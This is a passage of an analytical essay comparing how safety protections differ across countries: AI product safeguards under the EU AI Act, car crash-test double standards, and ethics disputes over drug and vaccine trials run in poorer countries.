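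Suppose the regulated country would bring in $10 million and complying costs $3 million. If the company can use the $1 million switch, it pays $4 million in total and stays. If the safeguard has to go into the trained model, the cheaper option is to keep it everywhere, which costs $20 million. The total is then $23 million, so the company leaves. A middle-sized country that demands a change to the model itself may therefore lose the product, whereas the company would have complied with a demand for an age check and stayed.

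This helps explain why the EU can ask more of developers than most jurisdictions can. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at 15% or more. The Commission estimated that the draft Act would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had ordered put the figure at up to 17%. Large companies would seldom abandon the EU over costs of that size. Nagrath (2026), however, argues in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI. A small service with few paying users in a country has more reason to leave, which may be why Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

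### The 2022 predictions so far

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the draft AI Act, one product and one requirement at a time. Four years later, most of their predictions are still untested because the EU has postponed the relevant rules.

| Product or rule | Would it spread? | Their reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Likely | Makers sell one product worldwide, and a change could mean repeating expensive safety studies | Too early: the high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the soonest |
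| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | International platforms are costly to split, but employers may want different things in different regions | Too early, for the same reason |
| Credit scoring and most government uses | Unlikely | Each region already has its own suppliers or products | Too early, for the same reason |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Depends on whether the final Act covers them and whether they need early changes | The Act covers them; the effect on users elsewhere is unclear |
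| Notices that a user is dealing with AI | Possible | Cheap to add and cheap to leave out, so reputation decides | Rules in force since August 2026 |
| Bans | Mostly unlikely | Companies can just keep the product out of Europe | First bans in force since February 2025 |

They also expected some requirements to spread more easily than others. Documents should spread easily, because a company that has written one for regulators can show it to everyone at almost no cost, as Anthropic does with its compliance framework. Improvements to a model's accuracy or its resistance to attack should also reach other countries if they are part of the shared model. Human oversight should spread less easily, because each new market may need more staff.

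The early evidence is more about what companies disclose than what their users get. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports that nearly half the companies citing the EU AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. However, that figure may just be the share of companies based outside the EU, some of which have to comply anyway.

The Act can also influence companies through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examines banks, fintechs and technology companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. Even where the Act doesn't apply to them directly, a European customer may write audit clauses into a contract or expect proof of good AI governance before buying. A Kenyan company that meets such a demand can use the same controls for its Kenyan customers or keep them for the European contract. Its choice will depend partly on the cost of separating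 the two.

### Reputation, lawsuits, borders and local rules

The rule so far leaves out the bad publicity a company could get if it's caught with two standards. Bradford thinks some companies can't risk letting customers feel that they count for less than Europeans, and Siegmann and Anderljung mention the criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. We can include this by adding the yearly cost of bad publicity to F. In the example with the $1 million switch, that cost would have to exceed $19 million to change the decision. This seems possible for something as visible as an age check, but unlikely for a filter that outsiders can't see.

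Reputation can also change L. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark, which declares that a product meets European safety rules, as a sign of quality. If a safeguard attracts customers, L is negative and the company should keep it everywhere, no matter how cheap the switch is.

Lawsuits raise F as well. A company that discovers a fault during a European risk assessment will struggle to convince an American court that it had no reason to suspect the same fault in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung speculate that some companies might respond by further separating their products and risk teams, so that a fault found in Europe would not be evidence of the same fault in the American version. The threat of damages is also weaker in countries where few users can afford to sue, so it offers the least protection to people who may already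 have little from regulators.

A German with a VPN can also appear to be in Brazil and get the version without the safeguard. The company then has to pay for better location checks or risk a fine, and either expense belongs in F. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this expense to be small, because regulators would probably accept a good-faith effort, such as checking where the connection comes from. A regulator that insisted on near certainty about users' locations would make the second version much more expensive.

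Some rules reduce F by forcing companies to keep separate systems. China, India and Indonesia have laws that require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. The draft AI Act required makers of high-risk systems to consider where people would use them, and Siegmann and Anderljung warned that a strict reading might require training on European data. Once a company has paid for a local version, leaving out a safeguard adds little to the cost, so even a small L is reason enough to leave it out. A government that requires a local version but not the safeguard may therefore make its own citizens more likely to go without it.

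## Cars: the same maker, different protection in a crash

Hyundai builds the Grand i10, a small hatchback, in India. *Hyundai SA responds to Grand i10 crash test controversy* (Woosey, 2026) reports that Indian buyers get six airbags as standard and South African buyers get two. This is a market variant, because somebody had to decide to build some cars with four fewer airbags. Cars are also useful evidence because language doesn't affect how well they protect people, which leaves law and money as explanations. National poverty is an unlikely explanation here, since India is much poorer per person than South Africa.

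### How crash ratings work

A new-car assessment programme, or NCAP, crashes new cars and publishes how well they protected the dummies inside, usually as a rating of zero to five stars. *Safety gains aren't global* (2013), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, traces the idea to a 1978 US government programme. It also describes the frontal test used at the time by Latin NCAP, the programme for Latin America and the Caribbean. In that test, 40% of the car's front hits a deformable barrier at 64 km/h. Engineers then measure the forces on the dummies and check whether the passenger compartment held its shape. Programmes now also score side impacts, child seats, pedestrian protection and equipment such as electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

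Star ratings are hard to compare across years because the programmes keep making the tests harder. Latin NCAP's rules for the period to 2029 add a dummy the size of a ten-year-old, a sudden swerve known as the moose test, and automatic braking at night, according to Parabrisas' *Latin NCAP actualizó su protocolo de seguridad* (2026). The Nissan Tsuru, which had no airbags, got zero stars in 2013. In December 2026 the Fiat Fastback also got zero stars, even though it has four airbags and its structure stayed stable in the frontal crash. Automotive Business' *Fastback tira nota zero na avaliação Latin NCAP* (2026) attributes this largely to the rear seats, which have no side protection for the head and no belt pretensioners (devices that tighten the belt in a crash).

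The charity Global NCAP also crashes pairs of cars from the same maker into each other. *One-off crash test to demonstrate safety standards in developing countries* (Tromans, 2016) described the plan for the first of these tests. The cars would meet head-on with half their fronts overlapping, at a combined speed of 80 mph (about 129 km/h). The test would produce no official rating, and a week before the crash the manufacturer did not know that Global NCAP was using its cars. The charity wanted a film that would persuade governments, car makers and companies with large fleets.

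### Four crashes

| Year | Car with less protection | Car with more protection | Safety equipment | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Nissan Tsuru, sold in Mexico | Nissan Versa, sold in the US | No airbags against airbags | A different and much older model |
| 2020 | New Nissan NP300 Hardbody, sold in Africa | Used 2015 Nissan Navara, made in Europe | ESC only on the Navara | A 1997 design against a 2014 design |
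| 2022 | Hyundai Grand i10, sold in Mexico | Hyundai Accent, sold in the US | Two airbags against six plus ESC | A different model |
| 2023 | Peugeot Partner Patagónica, sold in Argentina | Peugeot Rifter, sold in Chile | Two airbags against six; ESC on both | A 1990s design against its intended successor |

In the 2016 crash, the Tsuru's main structures failed and its driver would probably have died, according to Global NCAP's *Nissan Finally Take Zero Star Tsuru Out Of Production Following NCAP Campaign*. Nissan made both the Tsuru and the American Versa in Mexico, so it had the skill and the factories to build a safer car there. The United States had required crash tests for decades, while Mexico had no such rule in force. But the two cars were different models, which Motor1 describes as the cheapest sedans Nissan sold in each country. Nissan also sold the Versa in Mexico, so a Mexican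 with more money could buy the newer design, though not necessarily with the American equipment.

The 2020 pair has the same weakness. The cars collided at 56 km/h, and the NP300's cabin collapsed until the steering wheel pressed into the dummy, as IOL's *Nissan Navara demolishes NP300 in car to car crash test* reports. Global NCAP concluded that the NP300's driver would probably have died and the Navara's would have walked away. Motoring Research's *Crash test highlights vehicle safety ‘double standard’* found this unsurprising, because the NP300 dated from 1997 and had been off sale in Europe for over ten years. That doesn't excuse Nissan for still selling it new in Africa, but it means the company kept an old product on sale there rather than stripping down a modern one.

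Hyundai's pair was again its cheapest sedan in each country. *NCAP Warns of Double Standards Regarding Safety* (Andrade, 2022) gives the crash speed as 50 km/h. Global NCAP reported that the Accent's structure stayed stable, while the Grand i10's did not and its driver faced a high probability of life-threatening injuries. A less publicised Latin NCAP test from 2021 makes a fairer comparison because it used a car with the same name, the Accent that Hyundai sold in Latin America. That car had one airbag, five fewer than the American Accent. Latin NCAP's *Hyundai Accent + 1 Airbag* (2021) records a stable bodyshell, but scores of only 9% for adult protection and 7% for safety assistance systems.

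The testers anonymously bought two Peugeots, a Partner in Argentina and a Rifter in neighbouring Chile. The Partner's structure was unstable, and its driver dummy showed life-threatening injuries. A dummy representing a three-year-old was poorly protected in the Partner and had limited to good protection in the Rifter. Global NCAP's *Latest Car to Car Crash test demonstrates ‘zero star’ double standard* doesn't name any Chilean rule that the Partner would have broken, and says only that each car complied with the rules where it was on sale. Argentina's requirement for front airbags, due to start in 2014, may explain why the Partner had two, but not why the Rifter had six. Peugeot made the Partner in Argentina and the Rifter in Europe, so the choice of factory could explain the gap even if the two countries had the same rules.

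Campaigners chose all four pairs to make a point, and each test was a single crash. A heavier car also has an advantage in a head-on collision that it doesn't have in a barrier test. The four crashes therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of the industry. The results are still believable, because separate barrier tests had already given the Tsuru and the NP300 zero stars and the cars they were crashed into good marks.

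Cars that look alike provide better evidence of deliberate variants. In 2013 Alejandro Furas, then Global NCAP's technical director, compared the Nissan Micra sold in Europe with the identical-looking Nissan March sold in Brazil. The Micra got four stars in its frontal test and the March got two, and IIHS notes that side airbags were not even optional on the March. Furas later took Renault Kwids apart and found far more reinforcement in the windscreen pillars of the Brazilian version than in the Indian one. He also believes that makers use poorer steel and welding in some markets. The Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi Alliance did not respond to Autocar's questions.

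### What the makers say in their defence

Most makers answer that their cars are legal. SowetanLIVE's *‘Safety of our customers is our top priority’* (2018) reported that when the NP300 failed its first test in 2018, Nissan said all its cars "meet or exceed regulations in all countries in which they are sold". Hyundai Automotive South Africa's *Hyundai affirms safety standards of the Grand i10* (2026) points out that the car meets all 53 national requirements. It calls outside ratings useful but says they keep changing and do not override the law. These points are true, and a company does need to know in advance which standard applies, but they don't answer the campaigners' complaint.

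Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, goes further and says it sells models built to the strictest engineering and quality demands. Latin NCAP quoted this claim with some scorn after another Stellantis car, the Citroën C3, performed poorly, according to Revista Aire Libre's *Preocupante resultado obtenido en las pruebas de Latin NCAP* (2023).

The more serious defence is that buyers need affordable cars. Nissan described the NP300 as a reliable and affordable partner for businesses, and said it was already fitting two airbags and anti-lock brakes as standard. When Nissan (2016) announced the end of Tsuru production, it likewise praised the car as accessible and economical, and did not mention safety. R. C. Bhargava, chairman of India's largest car maker, Maruti Suzuki, has argued that even a price rise of 20,000 rupees puts a car out of reach for some families. The Hans India's *Small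 car makers must ensure safety* (2014), which disagrees with him, summarises his case that buyers who want more protection can pay for it, and that a basic Maruti is safer than a motorcycle anyway.

Bhargava has repeated the point about motorcycles for years. MotorBeam quotes him asking whether India should leave riders "out of the safety ambit" and apply European standards only for the rich. More recently he suggested that India copy Japan's kei cars, very small vehicles with lower taxes and lighter safety requirements, so that riders could afford to switch to a car (CEO Insights India's *Two-wheelers are riskiest in safety says Maruti Chairman R C Bhargava*).

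He may well be right about a family of four on one motorcycle, but the argument fails for buyers who would have bought a car anyway, and it has little to do with a pickup truck like the NP300. Competition has also weakened the claim about price, as Woosey notes that two of the Grand i10's rivals in South Africa, the Suzuki Celerio and Toyota Vitz, have six airbags as standard. He accepts that Hyundai is selling its most popular model in a very price-sensitive market, but finds the Grand i10's two airbags hard to justify when buyers in India get six.

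After three Maruti models scored one star each in 2022, Bhargava made two more objections. He said that airbag makers and other suppliers largely fund the testers, and that better ratings would not reduce the number of accidents (Autocar India's *Safety means taking measures to prevent accidents* (2022)). IIHS named the FIA Foundation, a road-safety charity, as Global NCAP's main funder in 2013, but the funding may have changed by 2022. He is partly right about accidents, because airbags don't prevent crashes. But ESC is designed to prevent them, and two of the three Marutis lost marks for not having it as standard.

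### Law, ratings and buyers

The campaigners disagree about what makes cars safer. David Ward of Global NCAP took the Tsuru crash as proof that countries need minimum crash standards. Furas told South African journalists that people in Europe owe their safe cars to published ratings more than to government rules. Europe has had both for decades, so its experience can't show which matters more.

The Mexican case can't settle the question either. In 2016 the government announced crash standards that would not cover all new cars until 2020. On the eve of the car-to-car test, Nissan said it would stop making the Tsuru in May 2017. The coming law, the published rating and the film all gave Nissan a reason to do so.

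India is more informative because its crash law and crash ratings arrived at different times. Global NCAP was already publishing results there in 2014, and that November it gave the Datsun Go and the Maruti Suzuki Swift zero stars, according to its *SaferCarsForIndia Timeline*. India's current crash standards took effect in 2019. Bhargava and Autocar India say they match Europe's, yet in 2020 Maruti's S-Presso, which had an airbag only for the driver, got zero stars for adult protection. Meanwhile, two Indian companies, Tata and Mahindra, were selling cars that went "well beyond minimum regulatory requirements", as Ward put it in Global NCAP's report on the S-Presso. All three companies faced the same law, so it can't explain why Tata and Mahindra did so much better. Ratings are a more likely reason, because the two companies could use theirs to advertise against Maruti.

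The Indian government started its own crash-test programme, Bharat NCAP, in 2023. Hore (2026) reports in *Report Card of BNCAP* that 21 of the first 24 cars tested got five stars for adult protection, and asks whether makers have improved safety generally or learned to "chase the test". Dhar (2026) reports in *BT Explainer* that by April 2026 Tata had ten models with five stars for both adult and child protection, and Mahindra had five. Even Maruti now has a car, the Victoris, that scored 31.66 out of 32 for adult protection and has six airbags and ESC as standard (Autocar India).

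These numbers probably overstate how safe cars sold in India are as a whole. Makers have little reason to submit a car that they expect to fail, and *Every car crash tested by Bharat NCAP so far* (Singh, updated in late 2026) lists only 37 rated cars on sale. The government plans to make the tests stricter from October 2027, according to NDTV. Still, the ratings plausibly explain why the Grand i10 has six airbags in India. *Bharat NCAP Should Not Be Mandatory, Says Maruti Suzuki Boss RC Bhargava* (Tarun, 2022) lists six airbags among the requirements for a good score.

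Some, but not all, makers have responded to ratings in Latin America. Hyundai's HB20, a Brazilian best-seller, got zero stars in 2020. It got three in 2023 after Hyundai made six airbags standard across the region, but its structure was still unstable (Global NCAP, *Latin NCAP’s latest result*, 2023). Renault's Kardian got four stars in 2024. Renault then added automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists, resubmitted the car and got five (Global NCAP, *Kardian is Renault’s first five stars and Taos renews top safety*, 2025). A Brazilian-built Nissan Kicks also got five stars in October 2026. Its door stayed shut in the side impact, unlike the door of the Mexican-built version (Profeta, *Nissan Kicks feito no Brasil obtém cinco estrelas no Latin NCAP*, 2026).

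Stellantis has hardly improved. None of the nine Stellantis models that Latin NCAP had tested under its 2020 rules got more than two stars, according to Global NCAP's *Latin NCAP's latest result* (2025), and the Fastback then got zero. Toyota, which Ward had praised in 2016 for fitting airbags in India before the law required them, got two stars for its Yaris models in late 2025 (Latin NCAP, *Top safety for Kia EV4 and Volkswagen New Tiguan*, 2025). Ratings seem to influence companies that want to compete on safety, but a company that would rather compete on price can ignore them until a law forces it to change.

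Ordinary buyers have put less pressure on makers than campaigners hoped. The NP300 was still a top seller in South Africa after its zero-star result, according to Wheels24's *Why these readers would still buy a Nissan NP300* (2020). Companies that buy fleets may have more influence. Ward told Tromans that worldwide, Shell buys only cars with four or five stars, and that a large mining company insists on five.

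Voluntary improvements can be partial, as two 2026 results from South Africa show. The Kia Sonet got one star and the Haval Jolion two, and both makers promised more airbags. Haval's parent company, GWM, will make curtain airbags standard on two future entry-level versions. Kia responded by adding another version of the Sonet with six airbags, which the more expensive versions already had (Global NCAP's *Two of South Africa’s best-selling cars fall short on safety*). South Africans under the same law can therefore get different protection from the same model, depending on what they pay.

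Estimates of how many lives better cars would save depend mostly on forecasts. According to a report that Global NCAP publicised in January 2020, requiring ESC in all new cars in the G20 countries could prevent more than 190,000 deaths and serious injuries. Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa did not yet require it. This figure combines deaths with injuries and estimates the effect of a legal requirement, not of ratings. Furas's figure for the Tsuru, more than 4,000 deaths on Mexican roads between 2007 and 2012, counts every death in which the car was involved, including some people who would also have died in a Versa.

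### What carries over to software

Carmakers have to pay for airbags in every car they build. Under the rule for when a second version is profitable, safeguards with this recurring cost are among the first a company will drop where the law allows it. The nearest equivalent in AI products is human moderators, whereas cost gives a company little reason to leave out a filter.

Cars also differ between countries more fundamentally than AI products usually do. Hyundai could add airbags to the HB20 within a few years, but the weak structure remained because changing it means redesigning the car. The trained model is a chatbot's equivalent of that structure, and a developer normally gives everyone the same one. A closer parallel to the NP300 would be a company that kept customers in low-revenue countries on an outdated model after moving everyone else to a safer one.

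Crash ratings would be harder to copy for chatbots. A car maker can't alter a car that a tester has already bought, and the next one off the line should behave in nearly the same way. But a developer can change a chatbot's filters overnight, so its rating could quickly be out of date. Buyers can also read the number of airbags in a brochure, but they can't see a chatbot's filters. Developers could learn to tailor their products to the test too, perhaps more easily than car makers, because training a model to refuse a known list of questions is cheaper than redesigning a bodyshell.

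Software has a large advantage over cars because a company can repair it after the sale. IIHS cites research showing that a new safety feature typically takes three decades to spread from a few luxury models through the cars on American roads. Mexico's last Tsurus were built without airbags in 2017, and ending production didn't protect the people already driving one. An AI developer that decides to protect Mexican users as well as American ones can often do so for all of them in a single update.

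## Drug trials: testing moved to countries with lighter oversight

A South African who buys a car with two airbags instead of six gets a less protective product. With drug trials, the problem is who takes the risk during testing. A company can test a medicine on patients in Peru and later sell the same tablet in Lima and Chicago, but the trial patients took it before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Some of them may also have gone without an established treatment so that researchers could make a comparison. The safeguards that protect people during a trial include informed consent, review by an ethics committee and proper care for the control group, the participants who don't get the new treatment.

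### How much testing takes place abroad

Of the 121 applications for drugs and biological products that the FDA, the American medicines regulator, approved in the 2008 fiscal year, 80% contained data from foreign trials, and ten contained only foreign data. Foreign sites enrolled 78% of the participants. These figures come from *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The report also cites a 2009 analysis by Seth Glickman and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that the 20 largest American drug companies were running a third of their trials entirely outside the United States.

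The FDA inspected only 0.7% of the foreign sites (45 of 6,485) and 1.9% of the American ones (102 of 5,459). It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had the fourth-largest number of participants.

Most inspections take place after the trial and mainly check the data, so they come too late to protect many participants. Review before a trial matters more. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on Americans must first send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days while officials look for unreasonable risks. A trial held entirely abroad doesn't need this review. The company can still submit the results to the FDA later if it followed Good Clinical Practice, an international standard for running trials.

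Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites and 58% of the foreign participants, so these figures don't show a general move to countries with weak regulators. One Swedish trial alone enrolled almost 83,000 people. Denmark and Norway were among the countries with many participants and no FDA inspections, but both have capable regulators of their own. Concern about weak oversight applies better to Central and South America, which had 7% of the foreign sites but 26% of the foreign participants.

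By the mid-2020s, more than half the studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, had sites only outside the United States. That share overstates offshoring because it includes local research, such as French hospitals testing treatments on French patients.

### Trovan in Kano

In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in the Nigerian city of Kano, Pfizer tested an unapproved antibiotic called Trovan on children. About 100 children got Trovan and another 100 got ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Some survivors were deaf, blind or brain-damaged, but meningitis itself often causes these disabilities in children.

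The deaths alone don't show that Trovan was worse than ceftriaxone. Families alleged that Pfizer had given the control group too little ceftriaxone, which would have endangered those children and made Trovan look better. They also said nobody had told them that the drug was experimental, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was treating children with a proven drug at the same hospital. Pfizer replied that the dose was adequate and that parents had consented orally. Pfizer also had a letter recording approval from the hospital's ethics committee, but the hospital had no such committee at the time of the trial. A Nigerian government panel later called the trial illegal.

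In 2009, a federal appeals court in New York let the families sue in the United States, reasoning that experimenting on people without their consent violates international law. The court relied partly on the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, two statements of research ethics. Pfizer settled with Kano's state government that year for $75 million and with the families in 2011, without admitting wrongdoing. Annas wrote in *Globalized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent* (2009) that observers had complained more than a decade earlier about researchers ignoring these codes in developing countries, and that the situation had not improved.

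If the families were right, what happened in Kano was wrong under almost any theory of research ethics. The next two disputes are harder to judge because they are about trial designs that the sponsors (the companies or agencies responsible for the trials) defended openly.

### AZT and Surfaxin

By 1994, doctors knew that the drug AZT could stop many pregnant women with HIV from infecting their babies. In a trial in the United States and France, a long course reduced the share of babies infected from 25.5% to 8.3%. The mother took AZT as pills for much of her pregnancy and received it by drip during labour, and the baby took it for six weeks after birth. The course cost about $800, far more than most African and Asian health services could afford.

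Researchers tested shorter courses of antiretroviral drugs in poorer countries, often against a placebo. In 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted 16 trials in developing countries of ways to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. In 15 of them, some or all of the women got no antiretroviral drugs. In the two American trials they found, every woman had access to the drugs.

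The heads of the American agencies funding many of the trials answered that the women in the placebo groups would not have got AZT anyway. In February 1998, a trial of about 400 women in Bangkok showed that a short course starting in the 36th week of pregnancy halved the infection rate, from 18.9% to 9.4%. Sponsors then stopped using placebos in the other AZT trials, and poorer countries had a treatment they were more likely to be able to afford.

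A dispute began in 2001 over a plan by Discovery Laboratories, an American company, to test a drug called Surfaxin on 650 premature babies in Latin America. Surfaxin is an artificial version of surfactant, a substance that keeps the lungs' air sacs open. Many premature babies struggle to breathe because they lack it. Half the babies in the trial would get a placebo, even though several surfactants already on sale in the United States were known to save lives. In Europe, the company planned to compare Surfaxin with one of these products.

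Defenders of the plan said that the Latin American hospitals had little or no surfactant and that the company would provide ventilators and better intensive care. Every baby might therefore have done better in the trial than outside it. After Public Citizen protested, the company dropped the placebo and compared Surfaxin with existing surfactants in Latin America and Eastern Europe. The FDA approved Surfaxin in 2012.

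### The best care in the world or the best nearby?

The argument for giving the control group the best treatment known anywhere runs as follows.

1. Researchers owe the people in their trials the same protection wherever those people live.
2. That protection includes any treatment already known to prevent death or serious injury.
3. The sponsor can provide the treatment during the trial, even if local clinics can't.
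4. The control group should therefore get it.

Defenders of local care start from a different idea of what it means to wrong somebody.

1. A trial wrongs its participants only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.
2. People who get the usual local care are no worse off, and may even benefit from the extra attention.
3. A poor country needs to know whether an affordable treatment is better than what its people get now, and a comparison with an unaffordable treatment can't answer that.
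4. The usual local care is therefore an acceptable control.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people are wronged only if they end up worse off. An employer who pays a starving man a few cents a day leaves him better off but still exploits him. The standard also gives sponsors a reason to look for places with poor care. If a company prices its drug too high for a country to buy, the drug's absence could then justify giving people there a placebo.

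Defenders can reply that sponsors might cancel trials under a stricter rule. A rule entitling a Thai woman in 1996 to the long course of AZT would not have helped her if it meant that nobody ran a trial near her. Sponsors also couldn't easily have provided that course in some places, because many women first saw a doctor late in pregnancy and few clinics could give a drip during labour.

Only some trials need a placebo to answer the country's question. Lurie and Wolfe thought researchers could have compared the short course of AZT with the long one. The Bangkok figures give defenders of the placebo some support, because a smaller share of babies caught HIV in the Thai placebo group than in the earlier one, where the rate was 25.5%. Measured against that earlier rate, the short course would have appeared to prevent 63% of infections rather than 50%. Either figure would have justified using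 it, though, so at least in hindsight the placebo group mainly made the estimate more accurate.

The case for a placebo was much weaker with Surfaxin. Doctors already knew that surfactants worked, the company could have bought one for the control group, and the redesigned trial showed that the company could test the drug without a placebo.

### What the Declaration of Helsinki requires

The World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and has revised it many times. The current version, the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the "best proven intervention(s)", with two exceptions. They may compare it with a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists. They may also compare it with a placebo, no treatment or a less effective treatment if they have compelling scientific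 reasons and this exposes nobody to an additional risk of serious or irreversible harm.

A placebo trial of a hay fever tablet could meet the second test. The AZT and Surfaxin designs would fail it if "best proven" means best proven anywhere. The text doesn't explicitly define the phrase that way, but it does state that no national rule should weaken its protections. The second exception would also make little sense if "best proven" meant the best treatment available locally, since people who would never have received a treatment could hardly face an additional risk from not getting it.

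The Declaration of Helsinki's rule on placebos used to be stricter. According to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision supported using placebos only where no proven treatment existed. RedBioética UNESCO (2024), a Latin American bioethics network, objects that the 2008 and 2013 versions loosened protections on placebos and on access to treatment after a trial. It still considers the Declaration less problematic than other international standards, which protect participants even less.

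The 2024 text of the Declaration of Helsinki allows research on particularly vulnerable groups only if it responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from it. Ethics committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country must approve an international trial. But the Declaration isn't a law, and since 2008 the FDA has asked sponsors of foreign trials to follow Good Clinical Practice instead.

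### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

The dispute over standard of care resumed in December 2025, when the US government awarded $1.6 million for a vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau, one of the world's poorest countries. Nearly a fifth of its people have hepatitis B, a liver infection that mothers can pass to their babies at birth. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends vaccinating newborns, but Guinea-Bissau vaccinates at six weeks and planned to add a birth dose in 2028 (Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026)).

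The Bandim Health Project, a research centre in Bissau linked to the University of Southern Denmark, planned to enrol at least 14,500 newborns. All would get vaccines against tuberculosis and polio, and half would also get the hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The researchers wanted to learn whether the birth dose affected babies' health beyond preventing hepatitis B. The main measure would be death, or a first hospital admission for infection, within 42 days (EconoTimes, *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed*, 2026).

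Bandim Health Project's *Ethical questions about the planned hepatitis B birth dose trial in Guinea-Bissau* defends the trial's design against the local standard of care. It says that no baby would get fewer vaccines than under national policy, and that the trial would make the tuberculosis and polio vaccines easier to get at weekends. Critics had accused the researchers of both depriving babies of an essential vaccine and exposing them to a harmful one. The paper argues that these claims "cannot simultaneously be correct", so experts are uncertain and a randomised trial is the right response.

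A hepatitis vaccine could save many people from liver cancer in middle age and still harm a few newborns. Measuring outcomes at 42 days would detect the harm but not the cancer deaths prevented. *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that the researchers planned to follow the children for five years, which is still far too short to see most of the deaths that the vaccine prevents.

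WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* calls withholding the vaccine unethical. According to Medical Brief, WHO also criticised the lack of even minimum protection, such as testing pregnant women and vaccinating the babies of those infected. The researchers replied that testing would create duties to infected mothers that the health system might not be able to meet. This difficulty is real, but it is a weak reason to leave a baby unprotected when the vaccine is already on site. Denmark, where the researchers' university is, tests pregnant women and vaccinates the newborns of those infected.

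The trial's lead researcher, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, said that ethics committees in both countries had approved it, as the Declaration of Helsinki requires. But approval provides little protection if a committee can't assess the science, and Guinea-Bissau's director general of public health said that the national committee had lacked the necessary technical resources (NOTUS's *Guinea-Bissau Suspends U.S.-Backed Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial Pending Review*).

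Guinea-Bissau's government suspended the American-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial in January 2026. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, said the trial had been cancelled because it exploited a shortage of vaccines, while the funders insisted it would go ahead (BMJ Group's *Controversial African vaccine trial likened to Tuskegee is “cancelled”*). The foreign minister then told Reuters that it was "not going to happen, period" (CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*).

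In October, after new reports that the trial might proceed, the health minister said his ministry had not authorised it. On 19 October, police searched the centre's offices and seized hepatitis B vaccines. Within days, Schaltz-Buchholzer confirmed that the trial would not go ahead because it lacked government approval. Officials are now considering introducing the birth dose in Guinea-Bissau in early 2027, which would be sooner than planned.

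### Why sponsors go abroad

Weak oversight is only one reason to hold a trial in a poorer country. Boyd (2009) explains in *Clinical Research in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that Glickman and colleagues divided the causes into "push" and "pull" factors. Wages are lower, and a large population makes it easier to find enough patients quickly. Stricter rules also bring trials to some countries, where the government requires local trials before a company can sell a drug.

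Disease burden can also be a good reason to run a trial in another country. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thought Glickman and colleagues were too negative. He pointed to a study of an HPV vaccine in Costa Rica, where cervical cancer, which is mostly caused by HPV, was common (Riska, in *Globalisering av klinisk forskning*). People in places where a disease is common have the most to gain from research on it, provided they can get the vaccine afterwards.

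Public Citizen's *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013) describes a business model that depends on quicker, cheaper trials and minimal oversight. These motives are hard to separate because light oversight helps make trials quick and cheap. One test is whether the sponsor would be allowed to run the same trial at home. Surfaxin is the clearest case because the same company planned to give a placebo to babies in Latin America and a real treatment to babies in Europe. Pfizer's reasons for choosing Kano are less clear. It needed many meningitis patients at once, which an epidemic provided, but it might not have been able to start so quickly under a stricter regulator.

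### Ethics dumping and the code against it

The European Commission popularised the term "ethics dumping", which *Decolonial AI* later applied to technology companies. In 2018 TRUST, an EU-funded project, published the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings*, which has 23 articles. Under one article, researchers should not carry out a study in a poorer country if a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict it. They may make exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries don't have, but must publicly explain why.

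This is more practical than banning every difference between countries. The AZT researchers could have tried to justify their placebo groups by citing the cost of the long course and the shortage of clinics that could provide it. Discovery Laboratories would have had far more trouble explaining why premature babies in Latin America needed a different control from those in Europe. The Commission applies the code to research it funds, but a company that pays for its own trial can ignore the code unless a government or a journal requires compliance.

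### AI health tools

Developers have run early trials of some AI health tools in lower-income countries. Google developed software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied its use in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). At the time, the software had the EU's CE mark, which Thailand accepted, but not FDA approval.

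The software rejected 21% of the photographs as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients whose photographs it rejected were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Laboratory tests had used good photographs, so this problem emerged only when it inconvenienced Thai patients and nurses. Thailand also had a strong reason to try the software, because it had only about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes.

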